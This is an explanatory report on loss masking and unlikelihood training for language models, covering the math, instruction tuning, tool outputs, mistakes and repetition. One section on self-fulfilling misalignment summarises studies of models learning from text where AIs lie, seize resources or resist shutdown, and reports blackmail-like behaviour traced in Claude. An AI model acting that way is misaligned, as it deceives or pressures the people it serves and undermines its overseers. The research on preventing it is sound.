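# Loss masking and unlikelihood training for text a language model should read but not imitate

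## What the training loss does to a piece of text

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting it a little at a time so that the writing becomes more probable. This applies to every word, so an insult in a forum thread becomes more probable along with the moderator's reply to it. Loss masking and unlikelihood training change the procedure for chosen words while leaving those words in the text for the model to read. Loss masking stops training the model to predict them, and unlikelihood training adjusts the model to make them less probable. Developers use these methods when they want a model to know about a kind of text without producing it. How well this works depends on what a model learns from words that it reads but never has to predict.

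### Tokens, predictions and updates

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. In the examples here each word counts as one token, a simplification that does no harm. Take this sentence:

> The user called her a worthless idiot and the moderator deleted the comment.

Given "The", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "user". Given "The user", it does the same for the third word, and so on to the end. During training, the model works from the true preceding text rather than its own earlier predictions, so it can predict all twelve tokens in parallel.

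The next-token loss scores those predictions. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the loss at token i as −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. The loss for a whole text is the sum of these terms or, more often, their average.

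Training changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. The training software computes the gradient of the loss, a list that gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single prediction, this pushes up the score of the actual next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes down the scores of the alternatives. A token with probability 0.1 therefore gets a stronger push than one with probability 0.8. The size of the push doesn't depend on whether the text is true, decent or something anyone would want the model to repeat.

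Every token after the first has two roles in this process. "Worthless" is a target once, when the model predicts it from "The user called her a", and is then context for the seven words that follow. Yuan and colleagues call these the target role and the context role, and point out that a token's own loss measures only the target role. The effect of using "worthless" as context appears in the losses of later words. The techniques in this report all change one or both roles for some of the tokens.

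### Why read a text and not imitate it

Content moderation is the clearest reason to train a model on text it should not imitate. Companies use language models to flag abusive posts, and a model can hardly flag kinds of abuse that were missing from its training data. Yet developers commonly remove toxic text from that data so that the model will not write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that removing it leaves models poorly equipped to recognise and answer harmful input. They see a similar problem with copyrighted books, which a model might usefully know about but should not recite.

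A less obvious reason concerns text about AI. The web has a lot of writing, including fiction and safety research, in which AI systems lie, seize resources or resist shutdown. A model that learns to continue such text may come to expect AIs to behave this way, and then do so itself when prompted to act as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what the developers intend.

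In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea on four models of 6.9 billion weights each. The baseline learned from 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, the first long run, and then from 50 billion more in midtraining, which comes before the training that turns a model into an assistant. For a second model, they used a blocklist to filter out most writing about AI. The other two got the baseline's data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

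The researchers then asked all four models questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. On questions that shared their scenarios with the synthetic documents, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose it 51% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI 9%. On held-out questions drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers generated no documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI left it at 40%.

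Choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so the harmful effect of the bad documents is a small move close to chance, and it did not carry over to the held-out questions. The improvement from the good documents is much harder to attribute to noise, and it persisted through further training. After all four models had received the same assistant training, and with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good documents scored 9% for misalignment, against 34% for the baseline. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad documents was also less misaligned than the baseline after that training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct, which would be a reason to let a model read such text.

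OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, describes a test of whether this effect extends beyond multiple-choice questions. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on as many bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training with no safety component. On the original questions, the copies still scored in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. That order did not hold in conversations or on tasks where the model acts as an agent. In conversation, the two document-trained copies mostly scored alike, at or above the third copy, and on one benchmark of concern for human well-being the copy trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents. Averaged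 over the agent tasks, the three did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's researchers guess that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, whatever the AI in the story does. They also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may be too few, that text inserted earlier in training might have a more lasting effect, and that they tried only one style of document.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported a more favourable result with other material. *Teaching Claude why* reports that both documents about Claude's written principles and fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably improved alignment, even though they looked nothing like the tests. The company also thinks that fiction caused some of the original problem. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reports that it traced blackmail-like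 behaviour in Claude to stories online. Geodesic Research, which ran the 6.9-billion-weight experiment, now describes its own method as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model has gone through commercial post-training.

There is fair evidence that text about AI can shift how a model answers questions about AI, but the evidence that this shift affects its behavior elsewhere is mixed. In the two controlled tests, every synthetic document was both target and context, so we can't tell why a model changed. It may have learned to write scenes in which an AI behaves well or badly, or it may have learned from those scenes what AIs are like. In the first case, removing the loss on the AI's bad actions should prevent most of the harm, but in the second, a model could learn the same thing from text it only reads.

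### Five treatments of one sentence

Suppose a developer does not want the model to write "worthless idiot". The table lists ordinary training first, then five other ways to handle the sentence containing that phrase.

| Treatment | What the developer does | Does the model learn to predict the two words? | Do later predictions read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Leaves the text and the loss alone | Yes | Yes |
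| Loss mask | Keeps the text and sets the loss on the two words to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlikelihood loss | Keeps the text and charges −log(1 − p) for each of the two words in place of −log p | It learns to give them less probability | Yes |
| Removal | Deletes the two words or puts a placeholder where they stood | No | No |
| Document filtering | Drops the whole document that contains them | No | No |
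| Disclaimer | Adds words such as "Do not copy the insult below" and leaves the loss alone | Yes | Yes |

A loss mask is a list with a one for each token that keeps its loss and a zero for each token that does not. Here it has thirteen entries, all ones except the sixth and seventh. It is easy to confuse with an attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can use as context. Every model of this kind has an attention mask that hides later words, since they would otherwise reveal the word being predicted. A developer could extend the attention mask to hide "worthless idiot" from the words after it, but the model could then not use the insult to predict those words. A loss mask hides nothing, as Wang and colleagues stress in their own version of the method, where the masked tokens stay fully visible to the rest of the text. The model still processes the masked tokens, so masking by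 itself saves no computation.

A loss mask also doesn't undo what the model has already learned. If the model learned to write "idiot" from a thousand other posts, zero loss on the word in this post won't reverse that. The unlikelihood loss does train the model to make the word less likely. Its penalty is small when the model already gives the word a low probability (0.11 at a probability of 0.1) and large when that probability is high (2.30 at 0.9). The size of the gradient on the weights follows a different rule, which is better explained with the method's original use against repetition.

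Removing the insult and filtering out the whole document both keep the insult out of training. After removal, the model still learns that a moderator deleted something, but it cannot learn why. The remaining sentence may also be ungrammatical, as in "called her a and the moderator", and if a placeholder fills the gap, the model may learn to write the placeholder. Filtering avoids these problems, but the model then doesn't learn about the moderator's action either.

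Unlike loss masking and unlikelihood training, adding a disclaimer does not change the training objective. The model learns to predict the disclaimer, and to predict "worthless idiot" in a text that begins with one. The loss formula does not determine whether the model also treats the disclaimer as a statement about the words that follow, because that depends on how the model generalises.

### A worked calculation

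Suppose the model gives four consecutive words from the sentence, "a worthless idiot and", probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Token | Probability | Next-token loss | Loss with the middle two masked | Loss with unlikelihood on the middle two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| worthless | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| idiot | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| and | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
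| Sum | | 4.83 | 0.92 | 1.24 |

Ordinary training gives a mean loss of 4.83 / 4, or about 1.21. Masking the two words reduces the mean to 0.92 / 2, or about 0.46. The model is the same in both cases. The second mean is lower because it leaves out the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so masked and unmasked losses are not comparable as measures of quality.

Dividing by all four tokens instead of two would give 0.23. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read another model's reasoning with loss only on the final answer, and divides by the number of tokens that keep their loss. The formulas in Wang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues are plain sums. The choice of divisor changes how much each token counts. Suppose one document keeps its loss on 10 of its 1,000 tokens and another keeps it on all 1,000. If the software averages within each document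 over the tokens that keep their loss, and then across the two documents, each of the 10 tokens has a hundred times the weight of a token in the other document. If it divides by total length, all the tokens that keep their loss have the same weight, and the masked document has little influence. Adding a mask in an experiment can unintentionally change this weighting, and some of the mask's apparent effect may then come from the weighting.

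### Why a masked token is not inert

In most cases, a token with zero loss still affects what the model learns, because of the model's structure.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer builds an internal representation of each token, a long list of numbers, and refines it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's representation draw on those of earlier tokens. When the model predicts the word after "moderator", it can use what it stored at "idiot". This helps because "deleted" is a much better guess after an insult than after a compliment.

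Suppose that "worthless" and "idiot" carry no loss, and that the model gives "deleted" too little probability, so the loss on "deleted" is high. To find the gradient, the software works backwards through every computation that fed the prediction. The gradient passes through the representation at "moderator", then through attention into the representations at "worthless" and "idiot", and from there into the weights that produced them. The update changes those weights so that next time the representations at the two insulting words are more useful for predicting a deletion. Wang and colleagues build their method on the fact that a masked word's representation still receives training, but only to help the model predict the acceptable words after it. Singh and colleagues make the same observation about masked reasoning.

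*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) splits the gradient for the computation at one position into a part for the prediction made there and a part for each later prediction. A loss mask removes the parts for predicting masked words and keeps the others. A model predicts each word from the position before it, so the word to predict at "worthless" is "idiot", which carries no loss. The gradient at "worthless" therefore keeps only the six parts from "and", "the", "moderator", "deleted", "the" and "comment". The word to predict at "idiot", the last masked word, is "and", which does carry loss, so the computation at "idiot" gets a training signal directly, without going through attention.

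The model uses the same weights at every position. An update that improves the representation of "idiot" in one text also changes how the model handles the word in others, including text it generates. The mask removes the direct incentive to produce the word, but the probability of producing it may still change.

Removing the text closes the route completely, because later words then have no representation to draw on. A developer can instead stop the gradient, so that later words still use the earlier representations but the software treats them as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient backwards through the model. Wu and colleagues did this throughout a text, for reasons unrelated to masking, and their implementation shows that the block is only partial. The model still reads the earlier words, and the weights that later positions use to extract information from them keep learning,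 so the model can still learn to connect an insult with a deletion. Each position also keeps the loss on its own prediction, so the loss on predicting "and" would still shape the representation at "idiot" unless the developer blocked that too.

Their results give some idea of how much the backward route contributes. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 with the gradient stopped. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33. In ordinary prose, a small model therefore gets most of the benefit of context from representations that were not trained for later use. The gap between training with and without the gradient grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. It was much larger on an artificial task where later answers depended on a quantity best computed in advance. In one setting of that task, the loss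 was 0.003 with the gradient and 1.03 without it.

These figures do not transfer directly to masked text, because the positions in the gradient-stopped GPT-2 were still trained on their own predictions, while most positions inside a masked passage are not. They do suggest that the gradient from later text matters most when that text depends heavily on the masked part. This gradient does not guarantee that the model learns from the masked text, but Wang and colleagues found that models get better at recognising toxic posts whose loss was masked.

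The effect of masking therefore depends on where the masked words are in the document. If the document ends with "The user called her a worthless idiot", no later prediction draws on the two masked words, so their gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. But training software often adds an end-of-document marker, and if the marker carries loss, a little gradient flows back from it to the masked words. The software may also pack several documents into one sequence. Unless an attention mask separates them, predictions of the first words of an unrelated document that follows can also draw on the masked words.

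## Prompts, tool results and mistakes that assistants read but are not trained to write

Developers use loss masks most often in instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it on requests, each paired with a good response. The model has to learn to write the response but not the request, which a person will supply, so developers usually compute the loss only on the response. This is called completion-only training. Assistants now also search the web, run programs and correct themselves, so one training example can contain text from several sources, and some of it may be wrong.

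### One transcript, part by part

A training example for an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a database or search engine, might begin with a user asking which of a company's offices opened first. The agent looks up the dates, misreads them, notices the mistake and gives the right answer.

| Part | Content | Loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to answer from company records | No | The developer writes this |
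| User request | A question about which office opened first | No | The user writes this |
| Model action | A database query for opening dates | Yes | The agent must learn to make such queries |
| Tool output | Leeds 1998, Porto 1994, Lyon 2001 | No | The database supplies this |
| Wrong step | A remark that Leeds opened first | Depends on the developer | The agent wrote it but should not have |
| Correction | A remark that 1994 is earlier than 1998 | Yes | The agent must learn to recover |
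| Answer | Porto | Yes | The user needs this |

The agent reads all seven parts, and the loss on "Porto" also trains how it represents the masked list of dates. For most rows, the rule is to mask whatever someone else will write when the agent is in use. That rule doesn't determine whether to mask the wrong step, because the agent wrote that step itself.

Developers must take care when marking where masked text begins and ends. Chat software wraps each part of a conversation in markers that show who is speaking, and Singh and colleagues found that some chat formats also insert an empty reasoning block into any response that lacks one. Unless the developer masks that block too, the model learns to write empty reasoning. Searching for the tokens of the block's closing marker is unreliable because the marker can split into different tokens depending on the characters next to it. Their software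 instead finds the marker in the plain text and then works out which token it ends on.

### Loss on the prompt

Completion-only training became standard without much testing of the alternative. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared completion-only training with training on both the request and the response, leaving out only the fixed markers of the chat format. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven instruction datasets. For every dataset, putting loss on the request as well raised the mean score over 18 standard language tasks, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

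The results were less even on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 judges a model's responses against those of an older model. With one dataset of long requests and short answers, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, it barely changed (33.1% and 32.9%). Shi and colleagues found that loss on the request helps most when requests are much longer than responses or when there are few examples. They attribute this to overfitting, because a model trained only on a few short answers soon memorises them, and predicting the requests as well slows the memorisation. They report that models trained with loss on the request had higher loss on the training data but lower loss on new data, which supports this explanation. They suggest the method for such cases, not as a replacement for completion-only training.

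Training on the request may also help when it is in a language the model barely knows, because the request is then a rare sample of that language. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, tested this with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and 30,000 synthetic school maths problems in nine languages. Two runs differed only in whether they masked the problem statement. Masking lowered average accuracy on a separate test from 39.4% to 38.7%, and from 31.8% to 29.7% when English and French were excluded. They concluded that training on the prompt was slightly better and did so in their later experiments.

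The scores for individual languages make this result look much weaker. The masked run did better in four of the seven languages (Igbo, Hausa, English and French). Most of its deficit comes from Yoruba, where it scored 19.6% against 25.6%. Without Yoruba, the masked run is ahead by 0.2 points on average. The test has 250 questions per language, so the sampling error on a single score is around three points. The experiment gives no good reason to think that masking the prompt hurts or helps. It does suggest that a developer working with a rare language shouldn't adopt completion-only training merely because it is the default.

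A developer can also reduce the loss on some tokens without removing it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes a scheme that weights prompt and response tokens separately. Completion-only training is the case where the prompt weight is zero.

### Search results in reinforcement learning

Masking matters more for tool output, at least in reinforcement learning. There, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the tokens of better-than-expected attempts more probable and those of worse attempts less probable. The size and direction of this change are set by a number called the advantage. This works for tokens the model chose, but in an attempt that includes a web search, many of the tokens are passages from the search engine. Without a mask, a right answer makes the model more likely to write the passages it retrieved,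 and a wrong answer makes it less likely to write them, even if they were accurate and the model misread them.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The model writes its reasoning and a query, the software appends three passages, and the cycle repeats until the model answers. The model is rewarded only when its answer exactly matches the reference. The researchers mask the retrieved passages out of the loss and divide the loss by the number of tokens the model wrote, so a long search result does not weaken the training signal from the model's own words.

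A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights answered 43.1% of questions correctly when trained with the mask and 34.3% when trained without it, averaged over seven question sets. The masked version scored higher on every set, by 6 to 13 points. The gap is large, but it comes from one model and one training algorithm. Switching to a different algorithm while keeping the mask lowered the same model's score to 35.0%, a drop about as large as the one from removing the mask.

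Masking made little difference for prompts but a lot for search results, although both are text from outside the model. The kind of loss probably explains much of this. Instruction tuning applies ordinary next-token loss to an unmasked prompt, so at worst some of the training goes toward writing user requests. Reinforcement learning makes the text of an unmasked search result more or less likely depending on whether the final answer was right, which may have nothing to do with that text.

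### Mistakes followed by corrections

A developer could mask the wrong step in the transcript, leave the loss on it, or cut it out. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared all three options in pretraining on program-generated maths problems. A typical problem describes how the numbers of backpacks in several rooms of a school depend on each other and asks for one of them. The solution computes one quantity per sentence, and each quantity can be computed only after all those it depends on. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, so nearly all errors are attempts to compute a quantity too soon.

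This set-up let the researchers add mistakes to the training data. Before each step, with a fixed probability, the program inserted the opening of a sentence about a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a special token that means "go back". The correct step came next. In the masked version, the words naming the wrong quantity did not count towards the loss. All models were trained on the same number of tokens, so models given more mistakes were trained on fewer problems.

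| Probability of an inserted error | Accuracy with loss on errors | Accuracy with errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Averaged over easier and harder test problems, accuracy improved when the model read mistakes during training, and it improved further with more mistakes. Masking the loss on those mistakes made almost no difference to accuracy. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% at an error probability of 0.5.

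The right-hand column shows what a model can learn from text without loss. With errors masked at a probability of 0.5, the model beat the one trained on clean solutions by almost six points, although it had seen fewer problems. Masking therefore did not make the errors a waste of space by reducing the data to ordinary correct solutions, as Ye and colleagues worried it might. The model must have gained something from reading the wrong steps, because the loss on the tokens after them trained it to detect the error and choose a better step.

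A model trained only on correct solutions already held the information it needed to notice errors. With a small addition to the trained model, Ye and colleagues could read off whether a quantity was ready to be computed with 99% accuracy. But the model lacked practice in recovering from errors, and they could not supply it afterwards with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA fell short both with and without the mask. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it took about as much data as pretraining on the mistakes would have.

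### When the model copies the mistake

A model trained on solutions full of errors may still rarely write errors itself. Ye and colleagues found that, at an error probability of 0.2, their model trained without a mask went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. They attribute this to the training data, where a correct step was still the likelier continuation at every point, so a model that favours its most probable continuations will write correct steps.

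The same reasoning can work even when half the steps begin with an error, provided the errors vary. Ye and colleagues give an example in which two quantities are ready and eight are not. With an error probability of 0.5, each correct choice has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06. A model that samples in proportion to these probabilities is as likely to go wrong as right, but one that always takes the most probable option goes right. In practice, the models in this condition did copy some of the errors. They went back two to four times per problem. Masking the errors reduced this but hardly changed the models' accuracy.

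If the inserted mistake were always the same one, it would have a probability of 0.5, against 0.25 for each correct choice, and would be the model's most likely continuation. Transcripts from a single agent are closer to this case, because agents tend to repeat particular mistakes, such as treating the first item in a list as the earliest. The maths results therefore don't show that a developer can safely leave the loss on an agent's errors.

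Whether a mistake is corrected also matters. In the maths data, a mistake takes up only a few words, and the token for going back always follows it. If a transcript contains an uncorrected error, nothing later in the text marks it as wrong, and ordinary loss treats it like any other step. Some actions also cannot be undone. An agent that learns to apologise after emailing the wrong person has learned to recover, but a developer would still prefer it not to send the email. Where mistakes are repetitive, uncorrected or harmful, masking them is the safer choice, and the model can still learn from any corrections that follow.

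Masking mistakes requires someone to identify them, which is harder when the model generates its own training text. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer can reward a faulty step in a successful attempt along with the good ones. *GRIT* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in models that reason about images containing text. It uses the model's attention to estimate which words of its reasoning rest on the right part of the image, and masks those that do not. On two benchmarks, this raised scores by 4.5 and 10.2 points over the same training without a mask. Masking random tokens lowered scores by 0.1 and 2.3 points, and masking the well-grounded tokens also hurt performance, so the benefit came from choosing the right tokens to mask. The experiment did not involve agents or tools, so it provides little evidence about how well this kind of selection would work on failed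 actions.

### Another model's reasoning

The remaining case is reasoning that a model should read but perhaps not imitate. Developers often train a small model, the student, on the written reasoning of a larger one, the teacher. The standard method computes the loss on both the reasoning and the answer, whereas EKLAV, the method of Singh and colleagues, computes it on the answer alone. At test time the student has to write its own reasoning before it answers, without help from the teacher.

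In their main task, the student judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query and answers "true" or "false". They split the teacher's reasoning in half. The first half goes into the prompt as a hint, after a filter deletes sentences that give away the verdict. The second half stays in the response, masked and unfiltered. They then rank passages by the probability the student assigns to "true" and score the top ten results from 0 to 100.

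Across four student models with 4 to 14 billion weights, EKLAV beat full imitation by 2.2 to 3.1 points on average, and it scored higher in 41 of 48 comparisons on single subject areas. In a sample from the 8-billion-weight student, the EKLAV version's reasoning averaged 198 words, compared with 312 under imitation, and it reversed its verdict in 5% of cases, compared with 16%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the imitating student had picked up the teacher's habit of making an early judgement and then elaborating on it.

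A control experiment with the same student suggests that masking alone does not explain the improvement. When Singh and colleagues left all the reasoning in the response and masked it, without a hint in the prompt, the student scored 30.3, slightly below the 31.5 from full imitation. EKLAV scored 34.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that the hint causes the improvement, but their design both moves the hint to the prompt and removes its verdict sentences, and either change could be responsible.

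In a second task, ranking tables, the researchers also included a student that never saw any reasoning. They put all of the teacher's reasoning in the prompt. On four question sets that contributed nothing to the training data, EKLAV averaged 90.5, imitation 87.5 and answers without reasoning 85.0, so the student did benefit from reasoning that it only read. Part of EKLAV's lead over imitation comes from formatting, because the imitating student more often produced output that the scoring software could not parse, which counted as zero. On question sets closer to the training data, imitation moved ahead by about half a point once the researchers doubled its output limit.

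The test scores show that the student improved, but Singh and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove it absorbed the teacher's way of reasoning. The teacher's reasoning often states the answer, so during training the student can find the answer in the text without reasoning towards it. The student's training loss fell about tenfold at the start of the second pass over the data, while the loss on new examples barely moved, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorisation. The gains also don't extend to every task. In an exploratory set of 29 comparisons on maths problems, EKLAV was less accurate in 23, and its accuracy was 5.9 points lower on average across all 29.

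*Post-Reasoning* (2026) reverses the arrangement. Its models give the answer first and then justify it, and the masked version puts loss only on the justification. That version answered more accurately than one with loss on both parts in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, including competition maths. The gains were between 0.8 and 4.2 points, with three training runs for each version. The tests scored the answers, even though the masked version had no loss on them. A plausible explanation is that learning to justify an answer improves how the model reads the question, which also helps it answer. The two methods differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that in maths, loss may be more useful on the explanation than on the answer.

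## Unlikelihood training against repetition and contradiction

Unlike a loss mask, unlikelihood training can weaken a behavior that a model has already learned. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. Repetition is a much smaller problem today, but researchers have since used the same loss against copying, contradiction and invented facts.

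### Why models repeated themselves

Language models in 2019 often repeated themselves. When Welleck and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, it listed a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. Repetition was worst with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

To measure the problem, the researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations. With greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in the continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in the original articles. The model also repeated recent words too often when predicting a single next word. Its top guess appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the true next word appeared there 49% of the time.

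The ordinary loss does little to prevent repetition. It depends only on the probability of the true next token, so a model that gives that token a probability of 0.3 gets the same loss whether the remaining 0.7 is spread over hundreds of tokens or sits on one repeated token. Greedy decoding picks the repeated token in the second case. The model also trains only on human text, so it isn't trained to continue well after repeating itself.

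Welleck and colleagues conclude that the loss is a primary cause of repetition, though they allow that the transformer's structure or human language itself may contribute. Their evidence is that repetition falls when they change the loss, but the new loss could reduce repetition without removing its original cause.

### Choosing the tokens to penalise

The token-level version needs no labels. At each position, the unwanted candidates are all the earlier words in the passage, except the word that really comes next. The loss at position t is

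−log p(xₜ) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)),

where the sum runs over the candidates c, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In "The user called her a worthless idiot and the moderator deleted the comment", the candidates for the last position include "user", "idiot" and "moderator". When the next word is a genuine repeat, like the "the" before "comment", it drops off the list. Common words turn up in almost any preceding passage, so the penalty also discourages the model from overusing them.

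Here every word in the text keeps its ordinary loss, and the penalty applies to words that might wrongly have appeared in its place. In the earlier "worthless idiot" example, the penalty replaced the ordinary loss on words in the text.

The sequence-level version works on the model's own output. The model reads 50 tokens of an article and writes 100 more by greedy decoding. The loss then penalises the tokens in any four-token sequence that has already occurred. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned models for 1,500 updates, using this penalty for about half of the updates and the model's previous training loss for the rest.

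The table gives the share of repeated four-word sequences on the test articles. Beam search decodes text by extending several probable continuations in parallel, here ten. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeats, greedy decoding | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
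| Ordinary, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the short stage of training on the model's own output. A test on a pretrained GPT-2 suggests that the sequence-level penalty, not the extra training, is responsible. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles reduced repeats only from 50.6% to 46.0%, while fine-tuning with the penalty reduced them to 4.2%. However, perplexity fell less with the penalty, to 18.49 compared with 15.82 for ordinary fine-tuning.

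Penalising tokens at random can also reduce repetition. In another run, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens the model had generated. Greedy repeats on the validation articles fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when the software picked out actual repeats. Greedy decoding always chooses the token the model rates most probable, so penalising any of the generated tokens makes the model's default choices less probable. Penalising a random 90% of the tokens left greedy repetition unchanged and halved the number of different words the model used.

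Crowdworkers also preferred the model trained with both kinds of penalty, choosing its continuations over the ordinary model's in 41 of 50 comparisons. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most probable tokens, crowdworkers favoured the penalised model by 47 to 33, which was not statistically significant, but a small group of language researchers favoured it by 30 to 6.

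Nucleus sampling reduced repeats in the ordinary model to about 1.5% without retraining, which is probably why it became the usual remedy instead of unlikelihood training. Combining the sequence-level penalty with the same sampling reduced repeats to 0.03%. This is well below the human rate, and the penalty has no setting for matching that rate.

### Copying and contradiction in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the loss to chat models and gave each penalised token its own weight, so they could aim to match how often people use it. In one experiment, the weight depended on how much more often the model used a word than people did, and it fell to zero once the model no longer overused the word. The model's use of the most common words fell by nine percentage points, to the human level,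 while perplexity rose slightly.

They also penalised repetition within a reply and copying from the conversation so far. Repetition was especially bad on a set of questions that call for long explanations, where 61.7% of the model's word sequences were duplicates. The penalty reduced this to 5.5%, and the answers shared more words with the human reference answers.

Contradiction requires a different source of penalised text, because software can't find a contradiction by matching words. Li and colleagues used a dataset of paired dialogue sentences, each pair labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. If a speaker has mentioned having two cats, for example, "They sleep all day" is compatible and "I have never owned a pet" is a contradiction. The model trains with ordinary loss on compatible lines and with unlikelihood loss on every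 token of contradictory ones. Li and colleagues report that this made its dialogue more consistent.

This step made unlikelihood training a general method for learning from negative examples. The loss can penalise any text that people or a classifier can label as bad, and later researchers tried it on toxic posts and in pretraining.

### The gradient on the scores

How strongly the loss pushes on a token follows from how a model computes probabilities. For each token i in its vocabulary, the model first computes a score aᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

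pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

Let n be the unwanted token, with loss −log(1 − pₙ). Three rates of change are needed:

- As pₙ rises, the loss rises at the rate 1 / (1 − pₙ).
- As the unwanted token's own score rises, pₙ rises at the rate pₙ(1 − pₙ).
- As the score of another token j rises, pₙ falls at the rate pₙpⱼ.

Multiplying the first rate by the second gives pₙ, the gradient on the unwanted token's score. Multiplying the first by the third gives the gradient on every other score, −pₙpⱼ / (1 − pₙ), which is negative because pₙ falls when another score rises. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the unwanted token's score goes down in proportion to its probability, and the other scores go up in proportion to theirs.

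The obvious alternative is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary loss so that training lowers the probability of the unwanted token. Its loss is log pₙ, with gradient 1 − pₙ on the unwanted token and −pⱼ on each of the others. The table compares gradient ascent with unlikelihood training for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Probability | Unlikelihood gradient | Gradient ascent |
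|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.1 |

Each unlikelihood gradient is 1.5 times the ascent gradient beside it. In general, the two methods push the scores in the same direction, and the unlikelihood gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by pₙ / (1 − pₙ), the odds of the unwanted token. The gradients are equal when pₙ is 0.5. Above that, the unlikelihood gradient is larger, which suits repetition because the model is often very confident in the unwanted word. When pₙ is 0.99, the ascent gradient on that token's score has a size of only 0.01.

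The token-level method also applies the ordinary loss at the same position. If the second token is the correct next token, the ordinary loss alone gives gradients of +0.6, −0.7 and +0.1. Adding the penalty with α = 1 changes them to +1.2, −1.15 and −0.05. This doubles the downward push on the first token, which is the unwanted one. The third token, which ordinary training would push down slightly, now goes up. Welleck and colleagues show that, when α is 1 and the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5, this happens to every token that is neither the unwanted token nor the correct one.

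### Why gradient ascent is less stable

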